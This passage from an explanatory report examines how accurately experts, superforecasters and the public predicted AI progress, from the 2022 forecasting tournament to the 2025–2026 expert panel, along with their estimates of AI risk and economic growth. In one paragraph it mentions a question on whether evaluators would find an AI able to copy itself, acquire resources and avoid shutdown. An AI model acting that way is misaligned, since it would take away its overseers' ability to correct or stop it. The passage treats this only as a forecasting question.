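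By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Within the same three years, the forecasters overestimated the spread of expensive industrial plant and underestimated what software could do, so the results do not fit a general rule that people expect too much of technology in the short run. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which partly explains why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were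 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and that such rules are hard to beat on these questions. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

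In their written explanations, forecasters looked for reasons why trends in AI would stop. The median superforecaster predicted that the largest AI training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and the median expert predicted $60 million. Hadshar quotes teams who thought costs had flattened out, cheap money was ending, laboratories were short of text to train on, and very fast growth usually falls back towards the average. The research group Epoch estimated that a large run cost $60 million in 2023, a year earlier than the forecasts were for.

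Doubts of this kind add up over decades. Epoch had built a model that uses trends in algorithms, hardware and spending to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. With Epoch's own inputs, which had spending on the largest training runs growing by 34% to 91% a year, the median date was 2036. When the institute used the superforecasters' slower rates of algorithmic progress and spending growth instead, the median moved to 2065. The model still gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.8% when asked directly. Part of that gap comes from different definitions, since the survey required an economic boom. The rest suggests that the superforecasters did not derive their distant forecasts from their near ones, or at least not with a method like Epoch's.

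### An earlier contest on the same benchmarks

Forecasters already had evidence that they could underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For MATH in 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. Almost all of the rise came from Minerva, a Google language model that raised the record from about 7% to 50%.

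The tournament's two mechanical rules did well across all subjects, but on MATH that year, predicting "no change" would have done even worse than the forecasters did. The rules did well overall because most of the things the questions asked about changed little.

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored the second round. He had registered forecasts in July 2022, and a year later the results were well within his expectations, with the MATH score of 69.6% at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU. Both rounds involved forecasts about a year ahead, so the time horizon alone can't explain why the first round's forecasts were so poor and the second's were mostly good. The people forecasting in the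 summer of 2022 had just seen Minerva exceed expectations.

Some tournament participants had apparently not noticed that a system had already scored 50% on MATH. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 score at 55%, meaning they were 95% sure that it would be no higher. They raised their forecasts later, and one participant cited the first round of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The final forecasts were still too cautious. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts', compared with the 5% chance that a 95th percentile implies.

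Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters. This surprised him, because the experts he had talked to in 2022 had underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters. He suspected that the tournament experts did better because they put in more effort. They submitted written numerical forecasts and had a small financial incentive, whereas the earlier experts had given their opinions in casual conversation.

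### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

If the forecasters who were right about 2024 share a view of 2100, that is a reason to take the view seriously. To check for this, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into quarters by their accuracy on resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. Accuracy had almost no relationship with beliefs about any of the long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

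On these questions, superforecasters were no more accurate than experts, and accurate people were no less worried than inaccurate ones. This undercuts a common argument for the lower estimates, which is that they came from superforecasters, who forecast well. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to judging long-term risk, because the test could have missed a real connection.

Luck makes a link between skill and low risk estimates harder to detect. A score on at most 38 questions reflects both skill and chance, and the chance part weakens the score's correlation with anything else. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. Suppose that share is a quarter and the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.3. The expected correlation in the study would then be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.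 With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a modest link could easily go undetected. The participants were also mostly capable forecasters already, and a narrow range of skill makes its effects harder to see.

Arguably, only the AI questions should count, since predicting the price of hydrogen has little to do with judging AI. The experts, who were more worried, did better on the four AI outcomes in the table. If those outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four measured the ability of similar systems to read and reason, so a forecaster who foresaw one leap would have been right about all of them. If they count as a single outcome, the results favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The true figure is probably closer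 to that range than to 65 to 1. The experts' larger errors on climate are another reason for caution, since specialists who expect rapid progress in whatever they study will seem to have good foresight in the fields that happen to advance quickly.

Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would be evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is the smaller part of the groups' disagreement. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts still gave extinction six times the probability that the superforecasters did. Benchmark scores are not direct evidence of whether an advanced system would pursue its own goals or whether governments would restrain it.

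Another, simpler reason to expect no correlation is that the two camps made similar near-term forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. Both camps would therefore be about equally accurate on the 2024 questions, whatever they believed about 2100.

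Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and who do so more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is reasonable evidence of bias, but someone who honestly expects a danger that builds slowly and leaves few traces in its first two years could make the same forecasts. The same explanation applies equally to the superforecasters, who will not face an outcome for 2100 either.

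The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't. When both groups think an event is unlikely, they learn little about whose forecasts are better unless it happens.

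### The debate between sceptics and worried forecasters

Discussion changed few minds in the tournament, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, because most of the arguing took place in written comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI. It released the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

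Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

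At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. This change overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

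Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards. People also resist changing their minds on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their intellectual opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

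The two sides' disagreement about 2100 turned out not to rest on different expectations for 2030. The organisers had hoped it would, because events could then have settled it. The most promising question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in most AI capabilities, which take up much of the public argument, mattered less.

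The METR question helps so little because the sceptics were almost certain that their opinion would be about the same in 2030. According to Karger, they gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so without the finding the sceptics' estimate should fall only to about 0.09%. Years without such a finding would have reassured the worried participants, but not enough to bring them anywhere near 0.1%.

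The sceptics and the worried participants gave nearly the same chance, 90% and 88% respectively, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

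The median sceptic put a 30% chance on AI causing at least one of several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, and the median worried participant put it at 40%. Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about *when* AI will become dangerous. The 2045 and 2450 medians support that interpretation, but the thousand-year question covered different outcomes from the question about 2100. It included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a steep fall in human well-being, while the 2100 question included only extinction or permanent collapse.

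A 30% chance spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.036% a year, or about 2.7% by 2100. That is more than twenty times the 0.12% the sceptics gave for existential catastrophe by then, so a longer horizon with constant risk doesn't explain the gap by itself. Either they considered the milder outcomes far more likely than extinction or collapse, or they expected the danger to grow after 2100. Because the questions differed, we can't tell from the answers how much each contributed.

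The two groups based their estimates on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, though they would change their minds if someone demonstrated a dangerous system. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. Many sceptics did not find their own estimates comforting. One wrote that the sceptics considered a 1% risk high, and another wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

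## A monthly panel of experts and forecasters, 2025 to 2026

The 2022 tournament lasted five months, so it ended before most of the near-term forecasts could be checked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, doesn't have that limit. Its members answer new questions about once a month, often for several dates between the end of the current year and 2040, and the organisers can repeat a question to see whether members have changed their minds.

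### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had taken part by the end of the first three surveys, or waves. They included 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult, so they invited highly cited researchers, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. The experts are therefore more prominent than the AI Impacts respondents, and fewer than a quarter of them are computer scientists.

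Each wave has five or six questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and also rewards accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. The organisers weight the answers to correct for this, which hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between the members of a group who took part and those who didn't, for instance if the laboratory employees who took part were unusually cautious.

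Experts and superforecasters on this panel mostly agree, though the experts expect slightly faster progress. Individual experts differ from one another far more than the two groups do. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the total variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### The same question at several dates

In the first wave, the panel forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

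| | Late 2024 (actual) | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.27% | 7.3% | 20% |
| Mayland | 0.27% | 2.2% | 17.3% |

Mayland assumed that the share would double every year. The experts' medians imply that it will triple every year until 2027 and then grow by about 40% a year. The two forecasts nearly agree for 2030, but the experts' figure for 2027 is more than three times his. Mayland thought they differed because the experts had underrated the regulatory and physical obstacles companies meet as they expand from city to city.

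The experts also expected AI's share of US electricity consumption to grow more in the first five years than in the following ten, from 1% to 7% by 2030 and then to 12% by 2040. They expected the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day to rise by nearly the same number of percentage points each year, from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. None of these forecasts has little change soon and a great deal later.

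Forecasts on another question do seem to follow that pattern. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. These figures imply a hazard of about 4% a year up to 2030 and nearly 7% a year from 2030 to 2040.

The rules of the prize can account for the whole increase. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. A solution must therefore appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030, which leaves a little over three years from the time of the survey instead of more than five. On that assumption, the chance that a solution appears is about 7% a year in both periods. Mayland worked this out, and he suspected that the rules had lowered other people's forecasts too. The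 written answers would show how many other panellists worked it out.

The same rule will distort the scores. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the Clay institute can't recognise it before September 2028. The panel's question about 2027 will resolve as "no", and Mayland, who gave it 2%, will score very well, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", since the institute announced the prize for the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after that solution was published.

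Both the experts' hazards come from group medians, which may not describe anyone's actual beliefs. Suppose three people forecast an event as follows:

| | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 5% | 90% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 30% |
| Third forecaster | 50% | 60% |
| Median | 20% | 60% |

The medians match the panel's answers about the Millennium Prize, but none of the three expects the chance to rise from 20% to 60%. One expects a breakthrough in the 2030s, and the other two expect little to change then. The real panel was just as divided. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Mayland's own answers, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, do form one person's curve, with a hazard of about 10% a year after 2030.

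### Task length and AGI in spring 2026

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts forecast that task length, as METR measures it at an 80% success rate, would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that the experts expected over eight months.

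The panel also forecast when AI would reach eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037.

These two questions allow an unusually clean comparison between horizons, because the same people answered both in one sitting, using the same measure. The experts expected a rapid trend to continue for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours takes another one and a quarter doublings, which at the same pace would happen around September 2027. The experts' date of 2030 implies a doubling every two and a half to three and a half years.

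The wording probably doesn't explain this, because the eight-hour question asked for a year, and questions of that form produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. The medians may still come from different people, and a forecaster could have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. But the superforecasters, who gave almost the same figure for 2026, expected a much milder slowdown.

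The experts' median year of 2050 for AGI assumed that it would arrive before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agree that it exists. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80% gives the overall forecast:

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance | Implied hazard since the previous row |
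|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% a year |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the 50% and 75% marks, the median year is about 2057, seven years later than the headline. This calculation multiplies the medians of two answers, and the result need not equal the median found by first multiplying each panellist's own two answers. The implied hazard stays between about 2% and 3% a year for 75 years, much like the averaged forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys.

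The panel's forecast of serious accidents and attacks is spread just as evenly over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey wave in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together, these answers imply about a 31% chance by 2035 and a risk of roughly 4% a year both before and after that date. The longer period is enough to explain the higher probability for 2050, without a turning point in between.

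### How the near forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with what had happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, hard problems | 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by 2030 (experts) | At least 33% by around the end of 2025 |
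| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, but AI passed 90% more than four years early. Even Todd had predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, and the record was already 40% at the end of 2025.

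The forecasts for the programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, went wrong even faster. The panel made them between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd reports a higher score, 53%, by the end of the year.

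This benchmark is coarse, however. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the problem set had only 15 hard problems, and that the four leading models had each solved just one when the panel was forecasting. A score of 33% is five problems and 53% is eight, while the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 amounted to two. The experts were wrong by a wide margin, but a handful of problems can move the score from the level they forecast for the next year to the level they forecast for 2030, so the five-year error exaggerates how far AI programming had exceeded their expectations.

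Panellists may have made the opposite error in forecasting AI-assisted work. The institute told them that AI assisted 2% of US working hours in late 2024, so those who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 were predicting a doubling. A later version of the research behind the 2% figure put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the true starting point was 4.1%, and the 5.7% measures the same thing, use grew by only about 40%, and these panellists overestimated growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

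Todd made his comparison in October, before most of the deadlines had passed, so his count could include underestimates but not yet overestimates. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may still turn out too high. The count may therefore look more one-sided than the final results will, although the timing doesn't explain FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores also passed the forecasts for 2030.

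Not every group of forecasters misses in this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answer in a separate survey was basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. The median was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking.

Todd traces his errors to two habits. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also been thinking of benchmark scores in percentage points. At low scores, progress is closer to proportional, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step and adds another two points a year will expect far too little. Todd says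 his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### Nine months of revision

By the spring of 2026, AI had overtaken some of the panellists' forecasts for 2030. The institute then repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI would matter in 2040. Panellists answered on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, the "technology of the decade", and electricity is at level 8, the "technology of the century". Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

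| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These figures cover only people who answered both times, so they don't reflect a change in membership. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The rise in the average is therefore a net figure, with many of the larger changes cancelling out.

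It's hard to say whether the panel should have moved further, because a high score in mathematics or programming is only indirect evidence about society in 2040, and level 8 was already a high starting point. If the average moves in the same direction wave after wave, the forecasters are probably adjusting too slowly, since forecasters who take in all the evidence as it arrives should be as likely to be surprised one way as the other. Two waves are too few to show such a pattern.

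### The 2030 scenario question

The panel's broadest question about the near future caused the most confusion. The organisers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days.

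The question asked experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's forecast was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario happening, but they are forecasts of vote shares. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

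A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then

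0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, so 36% should earn the best score. If it scored by the absolute size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely of the two worlds. A panellist with the same belief can therefore answer 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how they read the question and how the institute scores it. If a panellist with these views of their colleagues had arrived at 23% by the same calculation that gives 36% here, they would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

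Probably very few panellists made any such calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal suspects that many just gave their own probability. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had done so. If many did, the reported figure would be close to what the institute first claimed, but the answers don't show which panellists did this.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that the organisers can score forecasts of the panel's vote. Karger also argued that a stubborn panellist's forecast of their colleagues' answers is useful because it separates that person's views from the group's. He added that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepted much of this but recommended asking for the probability directly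 and adding the vote as a separate question. That seems right, because two people can give the same vote share when one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other thinks the panel will judge badly.

Someone who expects almost no progress has to choose "slow", the lowest option, even though that scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. A commenter on titotal's post noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. The 28% for "slow" therefore doesn't show that panellists expected even that much progress.

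A later wave, in May and June 2026, provides an indirect check on the 23%. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, as defined in the 2022 tournament, in a slow world and in a rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall estimates.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
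|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | not given |

An overall estimate should be an average of the estimates for each scenario, weighted by each scenario's probability. If the moderate scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one, the overall figures imply at most about a 24% chance of rapid progress on the 2030 numbers and 25% on the 2050 numbers. This calculation is rough because the figures are medians, but it suggests that 23% may be close to what experts believed, or somewhat too high.

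The table also connects the two horizons more directly than most of the panel's questions do. Experts thought that rapid progress before 2030 would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. What happens in the next few years therefore matters a great deal to their distant forecasts of risk. (For 2030, their overall estimate is close to the 0.35% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. For 2050, it is less than half the 5% given then.)

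### Forecasts of economic growth to 2050

Expectations about the economy depend much less on AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. It used the same three scenarios, but asked respondents for the probability of each. The average economist put a 61.4% chance on moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

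Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Because growth compounds, an economy that grew by 2.5% a year from 2026 to 2050 would end up about a fifth larger than one that grew by 1.7%, though 2.5% is still a familiar rate of growth.

The forecasts are more surprising for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected around 4%. The share of adults in work or looking for it would fall from 62% to 55%, and AI would account for about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues note that each of these figures has a historical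 parallel, such as growth after the Second World War or the size of the workforce before women entered it in large numbers.

If the economy grew 3.5% a year from 2026 to 2050, it would end up only about a quarter larger than if it grew at the 2.5% that people expected anyway. That is a modest gain from machines that can do years of research in days and work in any home or factory.

Slow adoption could explain it. The organisers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI *could* do and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations might delay its use. Economists who expected near-normal growth mentioned such delays, along with an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure, government responses and the slow effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. The tasks AI does worst may also limit growth. If machines make some goods and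 services very cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the rest, so those other sectors limit how fast the economy can grow.

On this account, expecting great technical progress by 2030 is compatible with expecting ordinary growth. The figures can be consistent even without a long delay. If the rapid scenario had a one in four chance and brought 3.5% growth, the other scenarios would need to average about 2.2% growth for the overall expectation to be 2.5%.

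Alternatively, respondents may have accepted the scenario but not followed its consequences far enough. US growth has long stayed within a narrow range, and a forecaster who starts from that history may add about a percentage point for AI regardless of the scenario. Some economists who reason from theory reach very different answers. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite theoretical models in which automated research makes growth accelerate. Adoption delays also justify modest growth forecasts less well for 2050 than for 2030, because the rapid scenario counts a capability only once AI has it as cheaply and reliably as a human worker, and firms would then have twenty years to put it to use.

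Economists disagreed much more about growth in the rapid scenario than about growth overall, which suggests that they took the scenario seriously and found its effects hard to predict, rather than simply repeating the historical average. Employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast as everyone else, 2.5%, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably doesn't explain the forecast.

So far the economic forecasts have held up better than the technical ones. Todd, who underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. This supports the view that slow adoption limits AI's economic effects in the first few years, but someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s could have made the same forecast for 2026.

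More progress on benchmarks may not settle the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy either. Karger and colleagues broke that disagreement down and found that most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

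## Short-range predictions by people who expect rapid AI progress

Most members of the monthly panel expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. People who think human-level AI is a few years away should make more accurate short-range predictions than the panel if they are right. Many of them made predictions for 2025 and 2026 that can now be checked.

### The AI Digest survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, asked forecasters what AI would be like at the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, so the 421 respondents don't represent any profession. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey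 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
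| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Unlike the panel, the respondents overestimated progress on some benchmarks and underestimated it on others. They were much less accurate on the two social measures, expecting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

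The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, and the record score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between them, within one percentage point of the outcome.

Out-of-date information explains part of the other errors. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, acknowledge that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a Cybench score of 45% when the survey listed 35% as the record. The survey's revenue figure was also too low, since the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error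 came from underestimating growth.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

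### Accuracy and expected dates for HLMI

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, where higher is better. The earlier group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, a difference that chance could easily produce.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that a naive reading of the respondents' accuracy on benchmarks suggests HLMI is on track for 2030, their median year. But the group that expected HLMI later was just as accurate, so the same argument would support its dates too.

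One year of results can't separate the groups well. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant yearly hazard, one with a median five years away and the other with a median fifteen years away. The first gives HLMI a 13% chance of arriving in the first year, and the second gives it a 4.5% chance. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours the second forecaster by only about 1.1 to 1.

Benchmark scores could in principle be more informative, and the earlier group did tend to forecast higher ones. But people can agree about next year's scores while disagreeing about how much they matter. According to Epoch AI, this is largely why Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expect different dates. RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Someone who thinks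 the main difficulty lies in handling that complexity can forecast a high RE-Bench score and still expect HLMI to take decades.

The sample's range of timelines was also too narrow for a strong test. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and few expected it around mid-century.

### Early results for 2026

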